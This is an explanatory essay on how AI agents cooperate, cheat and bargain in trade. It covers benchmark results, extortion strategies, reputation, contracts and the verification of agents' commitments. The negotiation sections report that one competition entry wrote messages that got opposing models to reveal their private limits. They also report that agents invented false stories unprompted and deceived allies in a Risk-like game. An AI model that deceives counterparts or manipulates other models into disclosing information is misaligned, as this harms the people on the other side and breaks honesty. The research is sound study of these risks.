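The table shows the results on a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The columns for single games show the average points in each game, converted to that scale.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust game | Traveller's dilemma | Public goods game | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.072 |
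| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.587 |
| Reputation, partner's record | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.321 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.227 |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.695 |
| Contract | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.801 |

Without a mechanism, five of the six models generally defected. The score is still above zero mainly because GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, cooperated about half the time in three of the games.

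Contracts beat repetition by 0.214 overall, but almost all of that gap comes from the traveller's dilemma and the public goods game. In both games, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round, before they had any earlier moves to respond to. Repetition did better than contracts in the trust game and nearly as well in the prisoner's dilemma.

Even the small gap in the prisoner's dilemma may be due to chance. Tewolde and colleagues also ran that game with other values of δ and other lengths of visible history. Of the five settings they tried, repetition scored lowest in the main one. In the other four it scored between 0.84 and 0.86, level with contracts. For a relationship like the buyer and supplier's, CoopEval gives little reason to think that a contract would add much to the prospect of meeting again.

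The average also doesn't show that two of the six models did worse with contracts than with repetition. Claude scored 0.56 with contracts and 0.62 with repetition, and GPT-4o scored 0.45 and 0.50. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 it would have had if nobody had contributed. Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 it would have had under full cooperation. Claude's results there varied widely between runs, but Tewolde and colleagues also describe it as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. A firm choosing between the modes would want to see its own agent's results as well as the group average.

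### When better-earning models spread

Tewolde and colleagues simulated what would happen if firms switched away from models that do badly. All six models start with equal shares of the population. At each of 1,000 steps, models that earn more against the current population gain share from those that earn less. Without a mechanism, the average score drops to 0.021 as GPT-4o disappears. With one, it rises to 0.992 with repetition, 0.999 with contracts and 1.000 with mediators.

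For example, suppose some agents in a population play tit-for-tat, the rest always defect, and δ is 0.8. With each week weighted by the chance of reaching it, two tit-for-tat agents average 2 each. When a tit-for-tat agent meets a defector, it averages 0.8 and the defector averages 1.4, while two defectors average 1 each. If the population is evenly split, tit-for-tat agents earn 1.4 on average and defectors earn 1.2. Tit-for-tat therefore spreads, and its lead grows because tit-for-tat agents meet each other more often. If the agents met only once, a defector would earn more than a cooperator in any mixture, so cooperation would die out.

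In this example, tit-for-tat spreads only if it starts with more than a quarter of the population. Below that, defectors earn more and take over. The near-perfect scores in CoopEval may similarly depend on a starting mix in which most of the models could already cooperate.

The simulation also assumes that firms can see what each model earns and switch for that reason alone. It calculates earnings from the original match-ups, so no model learns from experience and nobody introduces a new one built to exploit the survivors. Part of the rise comes from the weaker models leaving the average. The scores are therefore better evidence of which of these models would survive than of how any of them would behave under pressure. They do suggest that the advantage of contracts over repetition matters most while weaker models are still in use.

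### Strangers with a record

In theory, reputation can work as well as a fixed partnership if everyone can see how everyone else has behaved. Zhu, Lin and colleagues prove this in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* for a game in which no pair meets twice. Cooperation can hold if δ is at least the cost of helping divided by the benefit to the recipient. For the buyer and supplier, this threshold is 1/2, the same as for a fixed pair. If only the two agents in an interaction know what happened, cooperation can't hold at any δ.

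CoopEval's models didn't use records in this way. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against a stranger who had just defected, but they also cooperated less with a stranger who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no history. An agent therefore had little to gain by building up a good record. In 58% of their explanations, the models mentioned uncertainty about what the other players intended.

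Reputation worked less well when agents saw more history, although in theory the extra history should help. Suppose a supplier's agent is considering a new buyer whose agent paid another supplier late last week. The late payment might be ordinary cheating, or the buyer's agent might have been punishing that other supplier for cheating someone else. The supplier's agent can tell which only by also checking the other supplier's record. The fuller version of reputation supplied this information, but the average score fell from 0.321 to 0.227. Under the simpler version, the cooperation score in the prisoner's dilemma was 0.54 at a δ of 0.7 but only 0.32 at a δ of 0.9, although a longer future should make a good record more valuable.

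Tewolde and colleagues also tested the stag hunt, in which each player's best response to a cooperator is to cooperate. Mutual cooperation there is worth 5, and the models averaged 4.96 with the simpler reputation system, compared with 4.79 under repetition. Reputation failed when the models could gain by defecting and had to judge whether a stranger would cooperate despite the same incentive, so the problem was not simply that they couldn't read the records.

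One possible remedy is giving agents a shared way to interpret conduct. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde notes that the agents in CoopEval saw raw histories but had no way to agree on a norm for judging them. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, agents could publish comments about how others had treated them, from praise to harsh criticism. With this gossip, eight models cooperated 60% to 100% of the time. Without it, the four reasoning models never cooperated.

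That comparison overstates what gossip adds to an ordinary record, because the agents without gossip saw no record of their partners. In a more informative test, Zhu and colleagues replaced the comments with a 1 or 0, and cooperation fell sharply when the agents had no agreed meaning for the two numbers. Telling them that 1 was positive helped, but several models still did worse than with full comments. Agents seem to need both the facts and a judgement they can interpret.

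Models may not make those judgements well. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) finds that the norms that keep cooperation stable in groups all require helping only if every member is in good standing. Language models that judged reputations were too forgiving to prevent exploitation reliably in the long run. By contrast, CoopEval's models gave too little credit for cooperation when they had to act on records themselves.

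Whether an agent needs reputation depends on how many counterparts it has. Suppose a buyer's agent expects 99 more weeks of trade and picks a supplier at random each week. With 50 suppliers, it can expect about two more meetings with each one, which is enough for grim trigger to deter defection in the weekly dilemma. With 200 suppliers, it can expect only half a meeting with each, which is too few for direct reciprocity to work. If the buyer can't cut the list to fewer than 99 suppliers, CoopEval's results favour contracts or mediators over a published history of past deals.

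### Enforcement, clarity and negotiation

CoopEval's players barely negotiated, so the gap between contracts and repetition is weaker evidence for negotiation than it appears. Each player wrote one proposal that set a payment for every action, then voted. Nobody could make a counter-offer or argue for better terms.

The players also had little to negotiate over. Each contract applied the same payments to all players, so the payments cancelled out if everyone cooperated. The cooperative outcome in all four games already gave each player an equal share, so the players never had to choose among deals they ranked differently. If they had been able to hold out for a larger share, some would probably have failed to agree.

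Enforcement was perfect and free. Once everyone had signed, the contract's payments became part of the game's payoffs, so nobody had to detect a breach, prove it or collect the money. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents averaged 1.843 points with contracts and 1.770 under repetition. Repetition would therefore have been the better choice, even in the main setting, if an enforcer had charged each agent more than 0.073 points per meeting. On average over the four games, contracts would have stayed ahead until the fee reached 21% of the gain from cooperation.

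In CoopEval, contracting players could choose terms and have them enforced, while players in the repeated games could do neither, so the comparison can't separate the effects of choosing terms and enforcement. In Wyse and colleagues' board game, most of the benefit of contracts seemed to come from making promises reliable, so enforcement may also explain much of the gap between contracts and repetition in CoopEval.

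Tewolde suggests strategic legibility as a further explanation. A contract states how each action changes an agent's payoff, and a mediator reduces the final decision to whether to delegate. Under reputation, an agent has to read a history, work out what it predicts and decide how to respond. The models' explanations fit this account, since their reasoning was least complex when they decided what to do after signing a contract.

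In the stag hunt, however, contracts produced the lowest score of any mechanism, at 4.33 out of 5, and GPT-4o and Qwen still often failed to cooperate. A signed contract may be easy to follow, but agents first have to design a good one and recognise it when they vote. The simplicity of the game probably matters too, because repetition did well in the prisoner's dilemma, which appears often in training data.

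Some of the differences could come from the wording of the prompts. The follow-up study *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) told models how similar they were to their opponent. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma varied greatly between the nine models, and Gemini, Grok and Qwen-30B cooperated even when the prompt said that the similarity score was unavailable. Tewolde adds that the models responded similarly to arbitrary and meaningful scores. If mentioning an unavailable score can change what a model does, the way a prompt describes a contract or a reputation system might too.

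Tewolde is cautious about the ranking for similar reasons. CoopEval tests one or two versions of each mechanism, and he warns that the proposal-and-vote procedure may explain part of the success of contracts and mediators. A reputation system with an agreed norm could also have ranked higher.

### Repetition with talk, and with contracts

CoopEval doesn't test agreements enforced only by the prospect of future interaction. Tewolde and colleagues excluded cheap talk (non-binding communication) because it can't resolve a single-shot dilemma, so players in their repeated games had to settle on a cooperative equilibrium without talking.

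An opening conversation might have helped where repetition did worst, since several models defected before seeing anything from the others. In the experiment by Anwar and Georgalos, a single conversation made people much more cooperative with GPT-5.2. About one in five of the statements people made in it set out a rule for the repeated game. Silent players have to infer such rules from each other's moves.

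Messages also helped the small models that Lorè and colleagues tested, raising average payoffs in all four games by 0.4 to 1.0 points per agent per round. Across 96 combinations of model, game and context, messages made agents switch between actions less often in 71 and more often in five. All five used prompts that presented the game as a social or team interaction.

Other results are less favourable. The January version of *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) reports that repetition often didn't increase cooperation and in many cases reduced it. In the October version, natural-language messages lowered Mistral Large's cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Both versions compare decisions in the final round, where cooperation is hardest to sustain if the agents expect the game to end. In both, the agents also had selfish or cooperative personalities, which could change how they used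 the messages. These differences may explain some of the disagreement with Lorè and colleagues, who didn't tell their agents when the game would end.

Adding talk to CoopEval's repeated games might therefore not close the gap with contracts. In Shi and colleagues' public goods game, which had no stated δ, announcements didn't keep GPT-5.2 agents contributing.

None of these experiments gives the same models both a repeated game and an enforceable contract. In theory, using both lowers the penalty needed to deter defection. Suppose the buyer and supplier's δ is only 0.3. The prospect of future trade is then worth about 0.43 to each agent, too little to outweigh the gain of 1 from defecting. A contract alone would need a penalty of at least 1, but a penalty of about 0.57 would be enough if each agent also threatened to stop cooperating after a defection. If the enforcer caught only half of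 all breaches, the penalty would need to be about 1.14 with that threat and 2 without it. A firm that expects to meet its counterpart again could therefore use a cheaper or less reliable enforcer than a firm dealing with a stranger.

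## How each mode can be gamed

In CoopEval's population simulation, firms could switch among six existing models but could not build a new agent to exploit the others. A firm with enough money at stake would have good reason to build one. The firm would look for a pattern of actions that an agent relying on reciprocity responds to too leniently, and if the agent negotiates, the firm could also try to change what it believes.

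### Extortion

In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) proved that some simple strategies can force an opponent to accept an unfair split, which game theorists had long assumed was impossible.

Suppose the supplier's agent uses fast freight with probability 5/7 after a prompt payment and never after a late one. A prompt payment costs the buyer 1, brings the supplier 2, and gives the buyer a 5/7 chance of a fast delivery the following week. A fast delivery is worth 2 to the buyer and costs the supplier 1. On average, each prompt payment earns the buyer 2 × 5/7 − 1 = 3/7 and the supplier 2 − 5/7 = 9/7. The supplier gains three times as much as the buyer, however often the buyer's agent pays on time.

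| Buyer's agent pays promptly | Buyer's average | Supplier's average |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 1.43 | 2.29 |
| Half the time | 1.21 | 1.64 |
| Never | 1 | 1 |

The buyer's agent does best by always paying promptly, although this also benefits the supplier most. Each would get 2 if the supplier's agent reciprocated fairly.

*The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) gives a formula for such strategies. With the buyer and supplier's payoffs, an agent that wants χ times its partner's gain should cooperate with probability (2 + χ)/(1 + 2χ) after its partner cooperates. If χ is 1, the probability is 1 and the strategy is tit-for-tat. As χ rises, the probability falls towards 1/2, where the partner would gain nothing by cooperating.

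These averages assume that the relationship is almost certain to continue. If it isn't, the buyer's agent has to discount the fast delivery it hopes for next week. The expected return on a prompt payment is then 10δ/7, which covers its cost of 1 only if δ is at least 0.7. The longer the relationship is likely to last, the more room an extorter has. At a δ of 0.8, for example, the supplier's agent could lower its probability of fast freight to 0.625 before the buyer's agent did better by paying late.

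Keeping a longer record doesn't help the victim change the ratio. Press and Dyson proved that, against a player who remembers only the last round, any strategy with a longer memory gets the same scores as some strategy that also remembers only one round. A language model with a hundred weeks of invoices in its prompt might recognise the extortion sooner, but its only choice is still how often to cooperate.

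### Giving in and refusing

People tend to give in to extortion. In *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015), participants played against programs that used either extortionate or generous strategies. The extortionate programs scored higher, and half of them earned more than they would have under mutual cooperation. Participants cooperated with them as often as with the generous programs, and cooperated more as the games went on.

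The buyer's agent could instead refuse to give in and pay late until the supplier's agent offers a fairer pattern. In the long run, refusing costs the buyer 0.43 a week compared with giving in, and costs the supplier 1.29. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. Refusal can work only if the extorter notices it and can change its strategy. Against a fixed program that nobody is monitoring, the buyer's agent would lose money without getting better terms.

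Some ordinary reciprocal strategies remove most of the reward for extortion without having to detect it. If the buyer's agent uses tit-for-tat, the two stop cooperating and both end up with 1. If it uses generous tit-for-tat and forgives half of all defections, the extorting supplier averages exactly 2, the same as it would get by cooperating. If it forgives 37.5%, the supplier averages only 1.87. The buyer still averages only about 1.3 in these cases, but the supplier has no reason to choose extortion. The easiest victims are agents and people that always cooperate, as many of Anwar and Georgalos's participants seemed to do.

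Extorters also do badly against each other. Each answers cooperation with slightly less cooperation, so both end up with 1. Hilbe and colleagues found that this stops extortion from taking over populations unless they are very small. For example, win-stay, lose-shift averages 1.16 against the extorting supplier, which gets 1.47. But two agents using win-stay, lose-shift average 2 each, while two extorters average 1 each, so win-stay, lose-shift earns more in any mixture of the two.

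An extorter could avoid this problem by recognising other extorters and cooperating with them. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn’t everything* (2012) concludes that the advantage would be short-lived, because other strategies would evolve to defeat the recognition. A more durable approach is to judge opponents by how they play. According to *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2019), the best strategies in a large library cooperate with strong opponents and exploit weak ones. This requires remembering more than the previous round.

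Buyers and suppliers have a further problem because they form two separate populations. A supplier's agent that extorts buyers never has to trade with another supplier's agent, so it doesn't suffer when its strategy spreads. In simulations of two such populations, Hilbe and colleagues found that the side that adapted more slowly learned to extort the other and took more than 90% of the gains on average. The faster side kept switching to whatever scored best at the time, which was cooperating. A large retailer that applied one fixed policy to hundreds of small suppliers could be in the slower side's position, especially if each supplier kept tuning its agent to earn a little more.

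### Steering a partner that learns

An extorter can exploit a partner that doesn't understand the arrangement, as long as the partner learns from its results. Press and Dyson simulated a player that adjusted its strategy in small steps to raise its own score. Its opponent used a fixed strategy that claimed five times the learner's gain over mutual defection. In all ten runs they show, the learner eventually gave the extorter the highest score possible. With Axelrod's payoffs, where mutual cooperation is worth 3 and mutual defection 1, the extorter got 3.94 and the learner 1.59.

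Programmers can also train an agent to influence how its partner learns. An ordinary learning program changes its strategy in the direction that would raise its score the most if its partner's strategy stayed the same. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2018), Foerster and colleagues designed a program that also calculates how its own change would affect its partner's next learning step. Two such programs learned to play much like tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, while ordinary learners ended up defecting.

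Agents can also use the same method to exploit others. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi adapted it to language models in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025). Their trained models steered partners that were also learning towards exploitable play in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, and towards better joint results in games such as the stag hunt.

A counterpart has less opportunity to steer a model whose weights stay fixed during use. But if the firm using the model rewrites its prompt every month to improve earnings, the firm and the agent together still learn, and a patient counterpart could train them.

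### Last orders, false errors and new names

A buyer's agent can cheat more simply by defecting in the last week, if it knows when the relationship will end and the supplier's agent doesn't. In the weekly dilemma, the supplier loses only 2 from this, but a cheat can increase the loss by placing a much larger order before it defects.

The service in the earlier example is worth 10 to the buyer. If the price is 6 and δ is 0.8, future trade is worth 16 to the buyer, so its agent has good reason to pay an ordinary invoice of 6. But if the agent orders three times the usual amount and owes 18, the buyer gains more by not paying than it loses in future trade. If the buyer's firm has already decided to leave, the only limit on its gain is how much credit the seller's agent allows. A sensible seller's agent would cap the amount owed at well below 16, even for a buyer with a perfect record.

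A cheat that wants to keep the relationship can disguise its defections as accidents. Suppose 1% of payments arrive late by accident, and the supplier's agent acts only if it sees more than three late payments in 100 weeks. It will then wrongly accuse an honest buyer about 2% of the time. A buyer's agent that makes no accidental late payments can pay late on purpose three times without consequences, so it gains 3 and the supplier loses 6. If 10% of payments arrive late by accident, the supplier's agent has to tolerate 16 late payments to keep false accusations equally rare. The cheat can then gain 16 while the supplier loses 32, out of the 200 that each could have earned. Better records therefore reduce cheating as well as accidental retaliation.

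The supplier's agent could forgive at random instead of counting. As long as it forgives no more often than the limit on *q* allows, paying late on purpose is unprofitable, whatever the excuse. An agent that forgives every late payment with a plausible explanation lacks this protection, because language models can easily produce plausible explanations.

A cheat whose partner has stopped cooperating can come back under a new name. If agents trust newcomers, it could pay late every week under a different name and get 3 each time instead of 2. Friedman and Resnick analysed this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). One solution is to treat newcomers worse at first, for example by having them cooperate in their first week while their partner defects. Under this rule, a cheat that pays late and changes its name gains 1 that week, but gets 0 instead of 2 in its first week back.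 If δ is at least 1/2, it does at least as well by keeping its old name and cooperating.

These dues also fall on honest newcomers. Each loses 2 in its first week, and its partner gains only 1. Friedman and Resnick proved that when names are free, no arrangement can produce substantially more cooperation than one that imposes dues on newcomers. An entry fee would also work, but it could keep out honest firms that are short of cash. At a δ of 0.8, the fee would have to be at least 1.25 to outweigh the gain of 1 from defecting. Friedman and Resnick prefer a free identity that each participant can obtain only once.

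### Misstating what one wants

An agent can cheat in a negotiation without breaking a promise. If a service is worth 10 to the buyer and costs the seller 4, an equal split of the gain sets the price at 7. If the buyer's agent convinces the seller's agent that the service is worth only 8 to the buyer, the price falls to 6. The buyer's agent could also invent a preference. It might insist on Monday deliveries although Tuesday would suit its firm just as well, and then agree to Tuesday in return for a discount.

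Such claims can also destroy deals. If the buyer's agent claims the service is worth 5 and the seller's agent claims it costs 6, they will walk away from a gain of 6. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983), Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no bargaining procedure can complete every worthwhile trade if both sides pursue their own interests, either can refuse to take part, and nobody outside subsidises them. They assumed that only the buyer knows what the item is worth to it, only the seller knows its cost, and each sees the other's figure as a random draw from a range that overlaps with its own.

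A buyer with a high valuation of the item could save money by understating it, so a procedure that relies on the buyer's honesty must leave it at least as well off as lying would. The same applies to a seller with low costs, which could gain by overstating them. On average, the rewards needed to keep both sides honest add up to more than the trade produces.

The loss can be large. Suppose the buyer's value and the seller's cost are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10. Both agents name a price at the same time, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. In one equilibrium, the buyer's agent offers two-thirds of its value plus 0.83, and the seller's agent asks for two-thirds of its cost plus 2.5. If the value is 7 and the cost is 5, the offer is 5.5 and the asking price is 5.83, so they don't trade and miss a gain of 2. They trade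 only when the gain is at least 2.5, which happens 28% of the time, although trade would be worthwhile 50% of the time. Because the missed trades are the least valuable ones, the agents still get 84% of the possible gain, which is the most any procedure can achieve in this case.

More skilled agents would face the same limit, because it comes from their incentives. The limit disappears if both sides already know that a trade is worthwhile. If the service always costs less than 4 and is always worth more than 6, for example, a fixed price of 5 works every time. Repeated dealing can make the problem worse, because an agent that admits to a high value this week gives its counterpart a reason to ask for more every week afterward.

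### Warm and ruthless bargainers

The negotiation competition run from MIT in February 2025 (Walsh, *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*) tested which tactics work between language models. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025; published in PNAS in June 2026) reports the results. 278 participants from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents. The agents negotiated 180,098 times over the price of a table or chair, a rental contract or a job offer. GPT-4.5 rated each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (assertiveness on one's own behalf).

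Warm agents earned fewer points per deal than colder agents, but they earned more overall because they reached more deals. Dominant agents got better terms when they reached a deal, but they reached one less often. As a hypothetical example, an agent that takes 60% of the gain but reaches a deal in seven negotiations out of ten averages 42%, while one that takes 45% and always reaches a deal averages 45%.

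One entry, called "The Art of the Deal", had instructions to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. MIT Sloan reports that other agents routinely walked away from it, so it struggled to claim value for itself. Another, "Therapist 2.0", had instructions to build rapport above all else, then use what it learned by listening to get as much as it could. It did well on every measure. So an agent's friendly manner is poor evidence of its intentions.

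Some entries attacked the counterpart's model. One of the best at claiming value wrote messages that led opposing models to disclose private information about the offers they would accept. It could then reject any offer worse than the terms they had revealed. Its counterparts' ratings of their experience put it in the bottom 12% of agents, but they gave those ratings only after agreeing to the terms.

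Low ratings are also an unreliable warning sign. The entry that earned the most points in the rental and job negotiations prepared at length before each one and hid its reasoning from the other side, yet its counterparts gave it the second-highest ratings. They may have had good reason to be satisfied, since this entry was also among the best at finding terms that increased the total gain. But the ratings didn't measure how much more they could have obtained.

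Each negotiation was a single encounter, so a ruthless agent didn't risk losing later deals. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that warmth might matter more between agents that remember each other, although they didn't test this. The participants also wrote their own prompts, and those who asked for warmth may have written better prompts in other ways, so the results don't prove that adding warmth to a given prompt would help. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives and has to keep negotiating however badly the other behaves.

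### Worse terms that nobody notices

Even without deception, an agent can lose a negotiation because its counterpart uses a better model. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a marketplace that the company ran for 69 employees in December 2025. Claude interviewed the participants about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each received a budget of $100. Their agents then bargained with one another without consulting them. In the version of the market where employees actually exchanged the goods, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, and the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

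Anthropic also ran three parallel versions. In two of them, each participant had an equal chance of getting Opus or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Participants completed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are substantial because the median price was $12. In one case, the same broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

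Participants hardly noticed the difference. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 was fair to both sides, they rated deals made by Opus 4.05 on average and those made by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in another, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance. The group was too small to rule out that people notice a little. But participants were comparing lists of results from all four markets side by side, which an ordinary customer wouldn't have.

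Participants' instructions made much less difference than the model. Sellers who told their agents to bargain hard got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of this came from higher asking prices. After adjusting for this, Anthropic found no statistically significant benefit for these sellers, and it found no benefit for aggressive buyers either. The participants were colleagues who volunteered, and Anthropic didn't make the market especially competitive, so tougher instructions might help more elsewhere.

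The agents also made false statements without being asked to. While arranging for one employee to spend a day with another's dog, an agent said it had been slow to reply because it was busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that Claude had slipped into playing a person on the internet. This story was harmless, but an invented rival offer would work as a bargaining tactic, and the agent's own principal might not know about it.

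### Alliances over a long game

In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied manipulation between agents that meet repeatedly. Four players compete for territory in a game based on Risk. Each has a secret goal of controlling two particular regions, and the first to succeed wins. Once per turn, a player can open a private conversation with one opponent. The two might agree to share information, support each other with troops or avoid attacking each other, but nothing enforces these deals except how the other players react.

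In one game, for example, the Yellow player hid from Blue that their goals conflicted, and allied with both Blue and Green. It then persuaded Blue to attack Green. When Blue later betrayed Yellow, Yellow pretended to forgive it, renewed the alliance and accepted Blue's support. In turn 17, Yellow attacked Blue and won.

O'Neill and colleagues changed the prompt of one agent at a time in 162 starting positions and compared the results with those of unmodified agents. They counted a negotiation as deceptive if the agent's private reasoning showed it had sent a misleading message.

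| Change to the prompt | Wins | Agreements kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 70.6% |
| Use deception when necessary | 32.7% | 62.2% |
| Deal with only one partner | 16.7% | 77.0% |

The instruction to deceive raised the share of negotiations with a misleading message from 21.1% to 83.0%, but lowered the share of agreements the agent kept by only about eight percentage points. Most of the extra deception must therefore have been misleading statements that broke no agreement. An opponent that checked only whether the agent kept its deals would have seen little change. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest players, showed the same pattern without special instructions. It kept 77.7% of its agreements, more than the human players did, but deceived its counterpart in 31.2% of negotiations.

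Agents that stayed with one partner kept more of their agreements, as the theory of repeated games predicts. They also won less often, although that difference could be due to chance. Only one player can win, so every alliance has to end, and a loyal agent risks being the last to leave. Trade between a buyer and a supplier has no such rule, so the gain from deception in this game probably overstates what an agent could earn by deceiving a partner in an ordinary business relationship.

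Agents also won more often when O'Neill and colleagues told them to push for deals that favoured them, with their win rate rising to 30.9%. They still reached a deal in about 95% of their negotiations, whereas the counterparts of dominant agents in the MIT competition often walked away. Accepting a bad deal may have seemed less risky in O'Neill's game because a player could ignore it later. The models in that game were also newer, and neither experiment can show which difference mattered.

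### What a cheat needs and what its victim loses

To exploit a reciprocating agent, a cheat has to do something the agent can record, so extortion is fairly easy to detect. After 20 prompt payments, the extorting supplier will have used slow freight about six times. If only 1% of deliveries went wrong by accident, even two slow ones in 20 would happen less than 2% of the time. The buyer's agent can identify the pattern within a few months, but deciding whether refusal is worthwhile is harder. A new name or a secret plan to leave is harder to detect, but the agent can still record the late payment.

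To lie about what it wants, a firm needs only private information and a plausible story. The other side may never see evidence of the lie, because the deal goes through and both firms keep to its terms. Manipulating a model through the text of a message takes more technical skill, but many firms build their agents on the same few models, so a message that works on one agent may work on thousands.

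The length of the relationship determines which kind of cheating costs more. Suppose the seller's agent provides the service at the fair price of 7 and the buyer's agent doesn't pay. The seller loses 7 once, knows immediately and can stop delivering. If the buyer's agent instead lowers the price to 6 by lying about the service's value, the seller loses only 1 per delivery, but for as long as the price lasts. That is an expected five deliveries at a δ of 0.8 and 20 at a δ of 0.95. The lie costs the seller more than the unpaid invoice once the expected number of deliveries exceeds seven. Long relationships therefore make lying in the initial negotiation more profitable, even though they discourage open defection.

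Enforcing an agreement can protect a party that lied to get it. A contract in code would hold the seller to the price of 6 even after its agent discovered that the buyer had lied. A court might set aside a contract that one side obtained by fraud, but the seller would have to prove what the buyer's firm really thought the service was worth. If only the prospect of future dealings holds the seller to the price, its agent can reopen the negotiation as soon as it learns more. Regular renegotiation would limit the damage from any one lie, but it would also give both sides more chances to lie.

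A firm can also reduce what a manipulative message can achieve by having ordinary code enforce its limits, as in Cognizant's hotel demonstration. If the firm never gives the model its highest acceptable price, no message can make the model disclose it. The model can still disclose anything else in its prompt, and it will bargain less flexibly because it has to make offers without access to that price.

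## Whether an AI agent's commitments can be verified

A firm that has ordinary code enforce its agent's limits protects itself, but the firm on the other side can rely on those limits only if it can check them. Suppose the supplier's agent ships a crate because the buyer's agent has promised to pay within five days. To be sure of the payment, the supplier's agent would have to check four things:

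- whether the agent speaks for the buyer's firm and may promise this much on its behalf
- whether the program now running is the one the buyer's firm described
- whether that program will pay when the invoice arrives
- whether the payment has arrived.

The model's own statement doesn't settle any of these. An agent set up to pay and an agent set up to cheat can both write "we will pay within five days". Even if the sentence correctly predicts what the model would do today, the buyer's firm can edit the prompt tomorrow or switch to a newer model. Small edits can change behaviour a great deal. In Pal and colleagues' experiment, adding one sentence about maximising points made three cooperative models defect almost constantly.

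### Identity and authority

A digital signature shows that a message came from someone who holds a particular secret key. If the buyer's firm has published the matching public key, the supplier's agent can tie the promise to the firm. ERC-8004, a standard for Ethereum and similar blockchains, gives each agent an entry in a public register. Other registers hold other parties' reports on the agent and checks of its work. Google's Agent Payments Protocol limits an agent's authority with signed mandates that cap what it may spend for its user. If the mandate allows 500 a week, the supplier's agent can immediately reject a promise of 700.

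Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Web3 × AI Agents*, a survey since updated to September 2026, counted 530,266 ERC-8004 registrations on 16 blockchains. They also counted 432,913 payments on one network under x402, a standard under which an agent pays for an online service before receiving it, but noted that the economic volume is still limited. Registration doesn't show that a firm has only one agent, so a cheat can still return under a new name. Reid and colleagues list agent identity standards among the gaps in the infrastructure that safety controls depend on.

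Some newer blockchain accounts let an agent act under limited authority that the owner can revoke. This protects the buyer's firm from its own agent, but the firm could also use it to cancel the agent's power to pay once the crate has left. The supplier's agent needs either to know that this authority can't end before the invoice is due or to see the money set aside.

### Escrow and automatic execution

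In escrow, a third party or a program holds the buyer's money and releases it when the supplier meets an agreed condition. The supplier's agent then knows that the money exists and that the buyer can't withhold it after delivery, so it no longer has to predict whether the buyer's agent will pay. If a computer can check the condition directly, as with a transfer on the same blockchain or software that must pass agreed tests, code can release the payment without anyone's approval.

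Escrow doesn't establish whether the supplier did the work. If the buyer's agent decides, it can reject a good delivery, and if the supplier's agent decides, it can collect payment for an empty crate. They could appoint a neutral inspector, but inspectors make mistakes. Take the earlier service, which costs the seller 4, at a price of 7. Suppose the inspector passes good work with probability *g* and worthless work with probability *b*, and that worthless work costs nothing to supply. The seller expects 7*g* − 4 if it does the work and 7*b* if it doesn't, so it does the work only if

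*g* − *b* ≥ 4/7, or about 0.57.

Escrow suits work that is easy to judge, because it depends on the inspector's accuracy. An inspector that passes 95% of good work and 30% of worthless work is accurate enough for escrow to work even if the parties meet only once, but one that passes 90% of good work and 50% of worthless work is not.

### Hardware attestation

The supplier's agent might instead try to check the program that will make the payment. With remote attestation, a chip in the computer calculates a fingerprint of the loaded software and signs it with a key built in by the manufacturer. The supplier's agent compares this with the fingerprint of the software it expects. If the chip is sound and its manufacturer honest, a match shows that the machine was running exactly that software when the chip signed the fingerprint. If the fingerprint covers the prompt and the model's weights, the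 supplier's agent can also detect later changes to them, but only if it checks again before relying on the promise.

The fingerprint identifies the model, but even someone who knows the exact numbers inside a neural network can't tell from them whether it will later pay a disputed invoice. Attestation is more useful for a short program whose behaviour people can work out by reading it, such as code that releases a payment when a delivery scan arrives.

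### Legal liability of the principal

If the buyer's agent breaks its promise, the supplier could sue the buyer's firm. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) notes that the law doesn't generally treat an AI agent as a legal person that must answer for a breach, although the people or companies behind it may remain liable. Assigning the duty to the agent might not help, because the agent may have no reason to care about breaking it.

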